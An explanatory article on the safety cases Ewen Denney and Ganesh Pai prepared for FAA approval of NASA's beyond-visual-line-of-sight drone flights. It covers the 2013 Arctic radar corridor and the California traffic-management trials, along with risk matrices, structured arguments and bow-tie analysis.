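# Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai's safety cases for unmanned aircraft flights and their approval by the FAA

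## Why an unmanned flight needed a safety case

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai are computer scientists who wrote safety cases for unmanned aircraft flights at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. A safety case is a documented justification that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required one before it would let NASA fly unmanned aircraft beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), too far away for the pilot or an observer to see them. The FAA approved two safety cases that the pair worked on. One was for an Arctic science mission in 2013 that used a ground radar in place of human observers, and the other was for later trials with small drones in California.

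Both men worked at Ames for SGT, a NASA contractor. They had been studying safety cases for unmanned aircraft before the Arctic mission needed one, and afterwards they published accounts of how they built theirs. Denney, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody outside the military had previously won approval for such a case in US civil airspace. The FAA's guidance was also still new. The two cases show how an applicant and a regulator handled flights that the ordinary rules did not fit.

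### The duty to see and avoid

Section 91.113 of the federal aviation regulations requires pilots in the United States, whether flying by sight or on instruments, to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. The current wording, in the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires each person operating an aircraft to stay vigilant, weather permitting, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Section 91.111, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right-of-way rules* (2012), bars anyone from flying so close to another aircraft that they create a collision hazard.

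An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its ground station, control links and crew. Denney and Pai worked from the FAA's policy on how the flight rules applied to such systems, notice N 8900.207, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (January 2013). In July 2013 the FAA replaced it with N 8900.227, which had the same title and kept the provisions they had relied on. The FAA held that an unmanned aircraft is an aircraft and that the person controlling it is a pilot, wherever that person sits. The flight rules therefore applied, but with nobody on board to look out, the see-and-avoid provision "cannot be satisfied".

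The usual remedy was a visual observer, a trained person on the ground or in a crewed chase aircraft who watches for traffic and warns the pilot. The FAA required observers to see both the unmanned aircraft and the surrounding airspace with normal eyesight, which kept them close to the aircraft. They could use binoculars, but not as their main way of keeping the aircraft in view, and they had to warn the pilot before they lost sight of it. The FAA did not normally accept "daisy-chaining", a relay of observers along the route, and applicants who wanted to use it had to submit a safety case. A chase aircraft could go farther than an observer on the ground, but it needed visibility of five statute miles and put a crew in the air near the unmanned aircraft, which made it a poor option over Arctic sea ice.

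Equipment offered no easy way out. In mid-2013 the FAA stated that nobody yet had a certifiable system for detecting and avoiding traffic from an unmanned aircraft. It did not accept TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry, as a substitute for seeing and avoiding, and it had never approved onboard cameras as the only safeguard. It left radar open, on conditions. The applicant had to supply data to show that:

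- the radar could detect and track cooperative aircraft, which carry a working transponder, and non-cooperative aircraft, which do not;
- the system could head off a potential collision;
- its operators had suitable training and equipment;
- the pilot had procedures for using what the radar picked up.

### Permission for one operation at a time

A public body such as NASA got permission to fly unmanned aircraft through a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization (COA), which the FAA grants for a specific operation. A 2007 FAA policy notice traces the process to an earlier memorandum on public use of unmanned aircraft, for which demand was then growing fast. By 2013 the review had two stages. Air traffic specialists checked how the flights would affect air traffic control, and then an aviation safety inspector judged whether the applicant had dealt acceptably with the risks. The FAA combined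 the requirements from both stages in the final certificate. It could suspend or cancel a COA if the operator broke the terms or habitually failed to send in monthly reports. NASA needed no COA inside active restricted airspace, but it did need one in airspace that other people's aircraft could freely enter.

An applicant who did not want to follow the FAA's stated methods could propose an alternative means of compliance, which is a way of meeting a rule's purpose other than the prescribed one. The FAA would consider it only with a safety case attached. The FAA has already decided that posting observers in the standard way is good enough, so an inspector mainly has to check that the applicant will do so. That decision does not cover a flight that replaces the observers with radar, so the applicant has to show that the radar detects enough traffic early enough, and that relying on it introduces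 no uncontrolled dangers, such as the display failing when the aircraft is halfway along its route.

The FAA required the applicant to set out all the hazards and risks of the alternative method and the procedure, equipment or other method that would control each one. Denney and colleagues read the policy as implicitly requiring that the flights be acceptably safe and that the alternative method preserve the existing level of safety for everyone else using the airspace.

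Pilots and operators still request waivers of the see-and-avoid rule. The FAA's *Processing of 14 CFR § 91.113(b) Waiver Requests* (2026) updates the agency's instructions for handling these requests.

### What the FAA wanted to read

Appendix D of the notice gave a recommended format for the safety case. The FAA offered it as an example and accepted similar methods from government and industry, but Denney and Pai followed it. Its main parts were these:

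| Part | What the applicant supplied |
|---|---|
| Current system | The procedures and operating conditions before the change |
| Proposed change | The new method and the safety parameters it affects |
| Planning and affected organisations | Who takes part in the analysis, and how the organisations concerned work together on hazards |
| Assumptions | Any assumption that makes the evaluation more manageable |
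| System description | The procedure, its environment, the people and the equipment |
| Hazards | Each hazard with its causes, the system state in which it arises and its worst credible outcome |
| Risk analysis | The likelihood and severity of each outcome, with the type and source of the data |
| Treatment of risk | Further safety measures, and how they should bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
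| Tracking | How the applicant will follow the hazards and check the measures once flights begin |

In the body of the notice, the FAA also listed the minimum an applicant had to provide: a thorough description of the operating environment, the aircraft's capabilities, flight and accident data, emergency procedures and crew roles. On airworthiness, the applicant had to cover reliability data, redundant systems and the effects of each way the equipment could fail, including loss of the control link.

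The FAA planned to move this material into Order 8900.1, its standing guidance for inspectors, where *Volume 16 Unmanned Aircraft Systems* covers the subject. The FAA's later *Order 8040.6A* (2023) has its own risk matrix and template for unmanned aircraft.

The terms "current system" and "proposed change" in an application to fly a drone reflect how the FAA examines changes to its own air traffic services. The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Safety Management System Manual* (2008) prescribes five phases for any such change: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. Appendix D follows the same phases. The FAA was in effect treating an unmanned flight as a change to an airspace system that already worked, and the applicant had to account for whatever it added.

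### The risk matrix

The risk matrix is a grid that combines judgements of a hazard's severity and likelihood into one rating. The 2008 manual has five grades of severity: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and minimal. It also has five grades of likelihood: frequent, probable, remote, extremely remote and extremely improbable. Each of the 25 combinations counts as high, medium or low risk. A note adds that one combination is unacceptable if a single failure, or one cause common to several failures, could cause the outcome.

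The analyst first uses the grid to rate a hazard with only the existing controls, which gives the initial risk. The analyst then adds new safety measures and rates the hazard again, which gives the residual risk, and repeats this until the risk is acceptable. Denney and Pai treated high risk as unacceptable and medium or low risk as acceptable. In the Arctic case, they rated loss of the control links as a high initial risk and a medium residual risk.

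The FAA preferred numerical estimates but allowed verbal ones. Denney and Pai used the manual's verbal definitions because nobody had operating data on unmanned flights of this kind in that airspace. (The FAA has since replaced that edition, most recently with its *Safety Management System Manual* (2026).) A risk matrix filled in this way records expert judgement. When the analysts move a hazard from high to medium, they show the reviewer roughly how much they expect a measure to help, but they have to justify that expectation elsewhere in the document.

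### Reports and arguments

Other industries had been using the term "safety case" for longer. In *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*, slides on a software tool for building safety cases, Denney (2024) began their history in 1990, when the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended them for offshore installations. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted them later, and they are now common in the nuclear, medical and transport sectors.

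Denney and Pai's research focused on the structured argument, an explicit chain of reasoning from a safety claim, through smaller claims, to the evidence. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) defined a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which justifies the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe. At the time, Denney, Pai and Pohl were building part of a safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at Ames. They noted that the FAA's interim guidance already considered safety cases as an alternative way to comply.

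Six years later, Clothier, Denney and Pai (2017) used a looser definition in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*. They observed that the meaning of "safety case" varies with the authority and the guidance document, and settled on "a safety risk management artifact" that is comprehensible and defensible and gives a valid justification of safety. Both an FAA-style report and a structured argument can meet that description.

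Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language with six kinds of box. Goals state claims, and strategies describe how the claims will be supported. Context, assumption and justification boxes record the conditions under which the reasoning holds, and the sixth kind holds evidence. One type of arrow means "is supported by" and another means "in context of". A small diamond under a box marks an unfinished line of reasoning. The boxes link to documents such as test reports and hazard logs, so the diagram also works as an index.

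Clothier and colleagues gave a small example about a drone's lithium-polymer battery. Written out as an outline, it runs:

- **Claim:** the system acceptably tolerates battery failures. *Context:* an analysis of the battery's failure modes and their effects.
  - **Strategy 1:** show that the system tolerates every identified failure mode. *Justification:* together, the failure modes characterise how the battery fails.
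    - **Claim:** the design eliminates short circuits. *Evidence:* the results of a short-circuit analysis.
    - **Claim:** the design mitigates thermal runaway. *Unfinished: no evidence yet.*
  - **Strategy 2:** rely on redundancy. *Assumption:* the redundant systems fail independently of each other. *Unfinished.*

The assumption matters a good deal. If each of two batteries fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million. If the same overheated compartment can disable both, the second battery may add very little protection. The box lets a reviewer see which claim depends on the assumption and ask for proof, which the box itself does not provide. The two unfinished branches are just as easy to see.

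An applicant could put all of this into the FAA's format. The failure modes and redundant systems would go under airworthiness, the short-circuit analysis perhaps in an appendix, and the independence of failures several pages away in the section on assumptions. The reviewer would still have to work out that the benefit of the second battery depends on failures being independent.

Denney and Pai's main criticism was that the FAA's format concentrates on presenting "a compendium of evidence", while the reasoning that connects the evidence to the safety claims may often stay implicit. The FAA did ask applicants for some of this reasoning, namely how new measures would lower the risk. But Appendix D had no heading for explaining how those separate explanations together showed that the flight as a whole was safe.

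Denney and Pai wrote that arguments would "augment and enhance, rather than replace" the FAA's format. The argument would organise the core of the safety case, and the applicant would still need a plan for tracking hazards, partly to keep the argument consistent with how the crew actually flew. They also expected the diagrams to be easier to understand, and possibly easier to evaluate, but conceded that this needed more research. The Arctic approval could not settle the question, because the safety case that NASA submitted was a report in the FAA's preferred format. The GSN diagram of it in the 2014 paper illustrated what an argument could add.

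## The Arctic mission of 2013: radar in place of observers

The Arctic safety case covered flights for the Marginal Ice Zones Observations and Processes Experiment (MIZOPEX), a NASA campaign to study the sea and melting ice at the edge of the Arctic pack. Its aircraft flew in July and August 2013 from Oliktok Point, on Alaska's north coast, where the US Air Force has a radar station with a disused gravel runway. Most measurements were to be made over international waters. To get there, each aircraft had to cross 16 nautical miles of US airspace open to other aircraft, and the safety case dealt with that crossing.

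The campaign's scientists wanted to test the FAA's rules as well as study the ice. In *Investigations of Spatial and Temporal Variability of Ocean and Ice Conditions*, Maslanik, Adler and colleagues (2016) wrote that they designed the campaign to provide legitimate scientific reasons for exceeding the FAA's usual limits, such as flying only one aircraft at a time and keeping it in sight. Until the last week before they left for the Arctic, they had no guarantee that the FAA would agree.

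### The corridor, the aircraft and the radar

The aircraft crossed US airspace in a corridor that ran 17 nautical miles due north from Oliktok Point. The corridor was one nautical mile wide and extended from the surface to 2,000 feet. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles.) Its southern end overlapped restricted airspace R-2204, and its last mile lay in international airspace. Beyond the corridor, the aircraft flew under "due regard" rules, which make a government operator responsible for keeping clear of other traffic. NASA assessed that part of each flight separately.

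Two types of aircraft used the corridor. NASA's SIERRA cruised at 57 knots, and the smaller ScanEagle, which the University of Alaska Fairbanks operated, cruised at 48. Both could reach 80 knots. Only one aircraft could enter at a time, at 1,000 to 1,500 feet depending on the weather. A third, much smaller type, the University of Colorado's DataHawk, stayed inside the restricted airspace.

Ground-based detect and avoid (GBDAA) fulfils the see-and-avoid duty with ground sensors and procedures for moving the unmanned aircraft out of the way. The sensor at Oliktok was a Sentinel air-defence radar, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lessons Learned in the Arctic, Summer 2013*. It scanned 360 degrees every two seconds and had a specified range of 40.5 miles. An operator watched the radar display and told the pilots, who sat close enough to see it themselves, whether the airspace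 was clear.

Denney and colleagues focused mainly on non-cooperative aircraft, such as light planes and helicopters from the six nearby airports and heliports. They left aircraft with working transponders to air traffic control, and they ignored anything above 10,000 feet.

### How much warning the crew needed

The radar had to pick up an approaching aircraft early enough for the unmanned one to leave the corridor before the other arrived. The hardest case was an unmanned aircraft at the midpoint, as far as possible from either exit. Denney and colleagues worked out the distance as follows:

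1. A top speed of 80 knots, less a headwind of 10 knots, leaves 70 knots.
2. At 70 knots, the eight miles from the midpoint to either end take 8 ÷ 70 × 3,600 = 411.4 seconds.
3. Turning round to go back adds 30 seconds, which makes 441.4 seconds.
4. In that time an intruder flying at 250 knots covers 250 × 441.4 ÷ 3,600 = 30.65 miles.
5. A safety margin of one mile brings the distance to 31.65 miles.

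They then drew a cylinder of that radius, 10,000 feet high, around each end of the corridor. Together the two cylinders formed the threat volume, the airspace from which another aircraft could reach the unmanned aircraft before it got clear.

The assumed speed of 250 knots was cautious, since most non-cooperative aircraft in the area probably flew at less than 180. The assumed headwind was less cautious, since Maslanik and colleagues recorded strong winds on most days, with speeds approaching 25 knots. With a 25-knot headwind, the same calculation would give 554 seconds and a radius of about 39.5 miles. But the prevailing winds at Oliktok blow east to west, across the corridor, so a headwind that strong may have been rare.

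### What the flight tests found

The FAA required a test of the radar before the campaign could rely on it. Over three days the team tracked a chartered light aircraft flying various routes at 1,000 to 10,000 feet. They chose a radar site at the west end of the runway, where the hangar would block less of the signal. They also found that the radar's working range was 33 miles, not 40.5.

Denney and colleagues showed the radar's coverage in a diagram, and their figures allow a rough check. The radar stood at the southern end of the corridor, so a range of 33 miles just covered the southern cylinder's radius of 31.65 miles. The northern cylinder's centre was 16 miles farther away, so its far edge was 16 + 31.65 = 47.65 miles from the radar, beyond even the specified range.

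The table uses the published distances to calculate the warning time for an intruder at 250 knots, treating the area as flat. Denney and Pai did not publish this calculation. The crew needed 441 seconds of warning.

| Intruder's approach | Warning with a 40.5-mile range | Warning with a 33-mile range |
|---|---|---|
| To the southern end, from any direction | 583 s | 475 s |
| To the northern end, from due east or west | 536 s | 416 s |
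| To the northern end, from due north | 353 s | 245 s |

Radar coverage to the north was already incomplete before the tests, and the loss of range extended the gap to the east and west. Even for an intruder flying at 180 knots, the radar would have given only 340 seconds' warning from due north. Denney and colleagues acknowledged that the radar did not fully cover the northern cylinder, and safety there depended on procedures. Yet in discussing the test results they wrote that the radar's reach was "still large enough to cover the threat volumes", which cannot be right for the north.

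### Launch windows and escape routes

The shorter range also gave the display operator less time to judge whether an approaching aircraft would cross the corridor. The crew dealt with this mainly by flying only when the surrounding airspace was empty. The operator watched the airspace for a set period, and the crew could launch if no aircraft had entered the threat volume and none seemed likely to. An unmanned aircraft waiting to enter the corridor circled at 400 feet at the southern end, or at 2,000 feet at the northern end, until the operator called "all clear".

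If an intruder appeared during the crossing, the response depended on where the operator expected it to cross the corridor:

| Unmanned aircraft | Intruder expected to cross ahead | Intruder expected to cross behind |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound, in either half | Turn back and circle at the southern end | Continue |
| Inbound, in the northern half | Turn back and circle at the northern end | Continue at top speed |
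| Inbound, in the southern half | Continue at top speed while descending | Continue at top speed |

The descent in the southern half took the unmanned aircraft towards the expected crossing point. Denney and colleagues conceded that this descent carried "a comparatively high residual risk". But they thought the intruder was unlikely to descend as well, and expected the margins in the calculation to leave at least a mile between the two aircraft.

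The rule for outbound flights doesn't fit the timing calculation well. The threat volume allowed for eight miles, but an aircraft that turned back near the northern end would have almost 16 miles to fly, which takes nearly 14 minutes at 70 knots. It would at least be flying away from the crossing point.

If an intruder came from the north, which the radar did not cover, the crew would fly the unmanned aircraft at top speed to the nearest end of the corridor, changing its heading or altitude if necessary. Denney and colleagues judged this scenario highly unlikely because the intruder would be arriving from international airspace and would need permission to enter US airspace, so controllers could warn its pilot and redirect the flight. That reasoning relies on other pilots following the rules, but Maslanik and colleagues concluded from their time at Oliktok that operators of unmanned aircraft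 cannot assume that others will respect restricted airspace or read the official notices about it.

### The hazards that the radar introduced

Unlike observers, a radar can lose electrical power, so the second half of the safety case dealt with dangers that came from using GBDAA itself. The analysts asked how each function of the system could fail, and in what weather, location and traffic a failure would matter. They identified five classes of hazard and rated them all as high risk before any new safety measures.

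| Hazard | Residual risk | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| The radar fails | High / Medium | Turn back if outbound, continue if inbound, and alert air traffic control |
| The display fails or misinterprets the radar's signals | Medium | A duplicate display, with the same flight procedures |
| The control links fail | Medium | Backup links, and an automatic return to a holding pattern |
| A fast non-cooperative aircraft approaches from outside radar cover | Medium | Leave by the nearest end of the corridor |
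| An aircraft is directly above the radar before launch | Medium | Observers at the airfield check the sky |

The last hazard came from the radar's blind cone directly overhead, which was about a mile and a half in radius at 10,000 feet. The campaign therefore still used observers, but only before take-off. The FAA listed the operation as having no observers on the surface, which is accurate only for the crossing.

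Combining the five classes with the phases of flight and the direction of travel gave 26 scenarios that could end in a mid-air collision. Denney and colleagues singled out two as the worst. In one, the radar failed while an unmanned aircraft was flying home through the corridor. In the other, an intruder flying at 250 knots appeared at the northern edge of the radar's range while an unmanned aircraft was in the corridor.

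The analysts estimated the likelihood of a radar or display failure from the manufacturers' reliability figures, and the likelihood of a lost link from earlier SIERRA flights. For air traffic, they had little beyond federal transport statistics, which were too limited to estimate accurately how often the aircraft would meet other traffic. They still considered these statistics good enough for an initial rating.

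Denney and Pai did not explain the "High / Medium" rating for radar failure, although they had defined high risk as unacceptable. Perhaps the rating depended on the phase of flight, because an outbound aircraft could turn back, but one flying home had to finish the crossing with nobody watching for traffic on the radar. If so, the FAA approved a safety case in which the risk of at least one scenario remained unacceptable by their definition.

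If the radar failed, some protection remained. The crews flew only in good visibility, which gave other pilots a chance to see the unmanned aircraft, and its transponder could help controllers track it. But the FAA wrote that the northern latitudes have "little or no communication or surveillance assets", so the crews could not count on much help from controllers.

The analysts also left out human error and the airworthiness of the aircraft, assuming that NASA's training requirements had dealt with the first and its own reviews with the second. They left out cargo planes in the region, which could fly at 250 knots or more, because they assumed from past routes that these planes would stay away from the corridor. Excluding human error is the hardest of these choices to defend, because the method depended on one person reading a display correctly and warning the pilots in time.

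### What the FAA received and decided

NASA's report to the FAA contained the analysis and a plan to record air traffic during the mission, look for new hazards, and correct the safety case if the assumptions proved wrong. The GSN diagram came afterwards. Its top claim repeated the report's stated goal, an acceptable level of safety during the crossing. The two supporting arguments were that the applicants had dealt with the identified hazards and that the method complied with the regulations.

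The FAA also convened its own panel to study the risks of three Arctic operations planned for that summer, including the density of air traffic, and signed the resulting document on 15 July 2013. The campaign had begun testing its equipment at Oliktok three days earlier. As a condition of approval, the FAA required the ScanEagle team to post the aircraft's position online during flights. An FAA staff member also visited the site to watch the operation.

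The FAA later wrote that NASA's safety case "used quantitative analysis to determine probability of mid-air collision". This does not match the account by Denney and colleagues, who are the better source because they wrote the safety case. They graded likelihood in words because they lacked the data for numerical estimates. Their timing calculation produced a distance, not a probability. The FAA may have been referring to its own traffic study.

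The FAA turned down one part of the campaign, in which the Colorado team wanted to fly the DataHawk beyond the range of its control link and let it come down in the sea as a floating sensor. It rejected the application because the aircraft would be out of contact on purpose. It also refused to treat the DataHawk like a small balloon payload, and Maslanik and colleagues reported hearing informally that the safety case for this was insufficient.

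The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) has an appendix titled "The MIZOPEX Example: Flight Operations Denied". The title does not fit the whole campaign, since the FAA approved the SIERRA and ScanEagle flights and both types flew. It may refer to the DataHawk. Brian Argrow, a professor at Colorado who served on the National Academies committee, had been on the MIZOPEX team.

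### What happened at Oliktok

The campaign included 24 flights, totalling 54 hours, between 21 July and 9 August. The flight log of Maslanik and colleagues lists two flights by the SIERRA, 16 by ScanEagles and six by DataHawks, although their text gives four for the DataHawk. At most 17 of the flights could have used the corridor, because the DataHawks stayed in restricted airspace and one ScanEagle flight was a test over the runway. Seventeen flights are far too few to measure the risk of a rare event like a mid-air collision.

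People at the site generally thought the radar worked essentially as the team had hoped, although boats offshore may have caused some confusion. The radar had trouble with aircraft that flew across its line of sight. A Doppler radar distinguishes moving objects from the background by their speed towards or away from it, and an aircraft flying straight across has almost none. Denney and colleagues had noticed this in the tests and accepted it, reasoning that any aircraft on a threatening path would also be moving towards or away from the radar.

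Simple geometry partly supports them. An aircraft flying due west at 250 knots towards the northern end would close on the radar at about 219 knots when it came within range. Eight miles from the corridor, its closing speed would drop to about 112 knots and keep falling. The radar should therefore detect such an aircraft early but might lose track of it just as the crew most needed to know its position.

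The approval did not fully reassure other airspace users. The National Marine Mammal Laboratory, which was flying crewed surveys over the same waters, considered the campaign's early efforts to coordinate inadequate and was prepared to stop its own flights. The two sides eventually agreed on where each would fly every day, and MIZOPEX staff continuously monitored the survey aircraft's position.

The SIERRA was lost on its second flight, its first for science. About 60 miles offshore, its engine lost thrust and it glided into the sea. NASA's investigators found that ice had formed in the engine's air intake. The FAA dated the loss to 26 June, but that must be a mistake for 26 July, because the team did not reach Alaska until 9 July and the flight log lists both SIERRA flights on 26 July, local time.

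The safety case covered neither engine icing, because the analysts had left airworthiness to NASA's other reviews, nor international airspace, where the aircraft came down. The accident is therefore not evidence against their claim about the corridor, but it ended much of the planned science. NASA had only one SIERRA, and no other aircraft at Oliktok had a radar for measuring the ice. A ScanEagle could have carried a laser altimeter, but the team chose to concentrate on sea surface temperatures in the time left.

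### Military precedents and the claim to be first

Denney and colleagues claimed only the first approval outside the military, and they were not the first to work on GBDAA. A draft plan for ground-based sensing at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico guided their work, and after the approval they learned that the US Navy had been preparing a safety case for the Marine Corps air station at Cherry Point at the same time. Both projects were military, so neither contradicts the claim. Maslanik and colleagues made the broader claim that the campaign was the first demonstration of ground-based radar as a safety resource, which is hard to accept given the Air Force's work at Cannon.

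Denney and Pai used "civil" to mean non-military, but US aviation law classed NASA's aircraft as public, not civil. The FAA named a ScanEagle flight for the oil company ConocoPhillips on 12 September 2013 as the first civil and commercial unmanned operation. The aircraft flew from a research ship in the Chukchi Sea, off north-western Alaska, with a waiver of the see-and-avoid rule. Bad weather left only two chances to fly in five days at sea, and ice in the carburettor brought down one of the ScanEagles as it approached the ship.

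The FAA intended to use the 2013 procedures again. Its Alaska office identified 27 more places on the coast where unmanned aircraft could cross to international airspace, and the agency planned to use existing government radars to check that the corridors were clear. In 2015 the FAA also designated W-220, a warning area over the Arctic Ocean that Sandia, a US national laboratory, manages for experimental flights.

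## The California drone trials: many small aircraft beyond sight

Denney and Pai's other approved safety case covered several small drones flying at once over land, some of them BVLOS, in airspace that crop-dusting planes also used. The Arctic case covered one aircraft at a time, crossing a corridor over the sea. The California flights were trials for UAS Traffic Management (UTM), NASA's project to develop a highly automated traffic service for low-altitude drones. Operators would use it to reserve airspace, see what other drones were doing and get a warning if another aircraft came close.

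### The site and the dates

The 2017 papers on the safety case do not name the site, but Denney later identified it as Crows Landing in California's Central Valley. NASA described it as a remote, closed, private-use airfield 18 miles southwest of Modesto. The drones, some fixed-wing and some with rotors, had to stay inside an operating range, a volume of airspace reaching 700 feet above the ground. Other aircraft could fly through it. Clothier and colleagues reported that the range contained buildings, power lines, railways and road traffic, with a few small airports nearby. Light aircraft flew in the area, some perhaps without working transponders, and some crop-dusting routes crossed the range.

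The FAA probably approved the safety case in 2016 or 2017. Denney and Pai (2017) dated their UTM work from 2016 in a set of slides, *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, and the papers that report the approval appeared in 2017. The safety case was for the second of UTM's four levels of capability, which added flights beyond the pilots' sight. NASA had flown drones at Crows Landing in August 2015, but those trials tested the first level. Johnson, Jung and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Flight Test Evaluation of an Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Concept* that the tests up to then had stayed entirely within the pilots' sight.

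NASA held its main level-two tests outside California. In October 2016, it flew 11 types of drone at Reno-Stead Airport in Nevada, up to a mile and a half from their pilots. Observers kept watch whenever a drone was out of its pilot's sight. In the next round, in May and June 2017, six FAA test sites, none of them in California, flew under their own COAs, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) National Campaign II* by Aweiss, Owens and colleagues. Clothier and colleagues described the operations that the safety case covered as ongoing but did not say how many flights there had been, so their paper has no operating record to compare with the risk estimates.

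### A bow tie for one hazard

A bow tie diagram shows the paths from causes through a loss of control to harm, and the barriers on each path. Denney and Pai first used one in *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS* (2015), a study of an unmanned farm helicopter weighing up to 1,000 pounds. The study analysed a concept and was not an application to fly. Denney and Pai traced how a loss of control near the edge of the helicopter's permitted area could end in a crash where people lived. They then turned the barriers on those paths into design requirements, such as rotor blades that would slow the descent after an engine failure.

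For Crows Landing, the safety case contained many large bow ties. Denney, Pai and Whiteside (2017), in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, published simplified parts of three. One of them deals with a drone getting too close to a crewed aircraft:

| Element | In this diagram |
|---|---|
| Hazard: a normal activity that could cause harm | Drones fly BVLOS inside the operating range |
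| Threat: a possible cause of losing control | A crewed aircraft enters the range, or a drone leaves it |
| Top event: the loss of control | A drone and a crewed aircraft lose safe separation |
| Consequence: the harm | They collide in mid-air |
| Prevention barriers, before the top event | Avoidance manoeuvres, an independent flight abort and emergency procedures |
| Recovery barrier, after the top event | Last actions by the drone's pilot |

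Suppose a crop duster enters the range. The crews can steer the drones away from it, and if that fails, they can end a flight with a separate abort system. The emergency procedures include notifying air traffic control and broadcasting a warning on the radio frequency that local pilots share. These two steps are controls, the individual measures that make up a barrier. If the aircraft still get too close, the drone's pilot has a last chance to prevent a collision.

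Radar surveillance comes earlier in the chain of events, so it appears in another diagram, whose top event is the crewed aircraft's entry into the range. Radar can give the crews time to react, although it cannot keep the other aircraft out.

The remaining diagram has the same top event, but the hazard is aircraft without working transponders flying circuits around a nearby airport as they take off or land. Such an aircraft could turn towards the drones at short notice, and a drone that strayed out of the range could fly into the circuit. On one path, the analysts counted the radar and a visual observer as two separate barriers, so the safety case still relied on observers for some of the traffic.

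### Why separate diagrams drift apart

The three diagrams overlap because a crewed aircraft entering the range is a threat in the separation diagram and the top event in the other two. The barriers between that entry and the loss of safe separation must be the same in every diagram where they appear, since they describe the same response to the same event.

Analysts usually draw each bow tie separately and revise it as they learn more. In an earlier version, the Crows Landing analysts treated notifying controllers and broadcasting to local pilots as separate barriers, but they later merged them. If someone adds a radio call to the emergency procedures in one diagram but not in another, the safety case will contain two versions of the response, and the crew's checklist may match neither. Denney and colleagues warned that keeping the diagrams, documents and equipment consistent can become as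 critical to safety as the hazards themselves, citing the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

Separate diagrams can also make the risk look too low. Suppose the chance of a crewed aircraft entering the range is 1 in 1,000 from the causes in one diagram and 2 in 1,000 from different causes in another. The total chance is about 3 in 1,000, which neither diagram shows.

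Denney and Pai's solution was the safety architecture, a single model from which software draws all the bow ties. It starts with one list of every event, barrier and control. For each hazard, the analysts connect items from the list into a network that runs from the earliest causes to the final harm. To get a bow tie, they choose one event as the top event, and the software shows the paths to the nearest events on either side. If they then choose the next event toward the harm, the old top event becomes a threat. A change made in one diagram changes the network, so it also changes every other diagram that uses the same part of the network.

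The software is AdvoCATE, a safety-case tool that Denney and Pai developed with colleagues at Ames. It also checks the network for mistakes, flagging any path between two events that has no barrier. It warns when the same control appears twice on one path, because a control that has failed once may not help later.

In one example, the analysts split the loss of safe separation into two events, getting too close and then nearly colliding. AdvoCATE flagged the gap between them, where an automatic collision-avoidance system would act if the drones carried one. Such checks can reveal gaps and contradictions, but not the analysts' mistaken beliefs about local air traffic, because a wrong estimate would appear consistently in every diagram.

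### Calculating the residual risk

The network also provides a way to estimate how much risk remains. For each path, the analysts multiply the probability of the threat by the probability that each barrier fails. With invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a crewed aircraft entering the range during a day's flying is 1 in 100. Suppose also that the avoidance manoeuvre and the flight abort each fail 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, the chance that the aircraft enters and both barriers fail is:

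0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The result changes if one cause can disable both barriers. Suppose both commands travel over the same radio link, and half of each barrier's failures happen because the link is down. Considered on its own, each barrier still fails 1 time in 10.

| How the two barriers fail (invented numbers) | Chance that both fail | Chance for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
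| Independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of each barrier's failures come from the shared link | About 1 in 19 | About 1 in 1,900 |
| Always together | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared link makes the outcome about five times as likely. In the last row, the second barrier adds nothing.

Where several paths lead to the same event, the analysts combine their probabilities by the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two paths, they add the probabilities and subtract the chance that both happen, which would otherwise be counted twice. If one path had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 2 in 10,000, the total would be just under 3 in 10,000.

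According to Denney's 2024 slides, the method assumes that threats occur independently of each other, and that barriers and the controls within them also fail independently. It also assumes that a threat always leads to the top event if nothing stops it. This last assumption is cautious, since a plane could cross the range without going near a drone. Assuming independence usually understates the risk, because barriers that share a cause of failure tend to fail together.

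The analysts then use the probability and the worst credible severity to look up the risk rating in the FAA's risk matrix. In an example from the 2017 slides, an encounter with a light aircraft is rated probable at first, and extremely remote once the crew can detect and avoid traffic or terminate the flight. The example also lowers the severity of a mid-air collision from catastrophic to hazardous. Denney and Pai did not explain this, and it is hard to see why these measures would make a collision less deadly as well as less likely.

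### Arguing that barriers fail independently

In the helicopter study, Denney and Pai wrote that analysts cannot assume independence without justification, and gave poor maintenance as an example of a shared cause of failure. Scheduled maintenance was a barrier against mechanical failure. If mechanics neglected it, both the engine and the rotor mechanism meant to slow the fall might fail.

For the California trials, Clothier and colleagues published part of a structured argument that the surveillance and avoidance barriers are independent. One of its four lines of reasoning was that the applicant had dealt with causes that could make both barriers fail. Others were based on diversity, meaning that the barriers were built differently and used different data. An analysis of common failures could serve as evidence. Reviewers could also check the bow ties for controls shared by both barriers,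 or for conditions such as bad weather that could weaken both.

Surveillance and avoidance are a difficult pair to defend in this way, because avoidance depends on surveillance even when the two use different hardware. If the radar misses an aircraft and nobody else sees it, the crew has no reason to start an avoidance manoeuvre.

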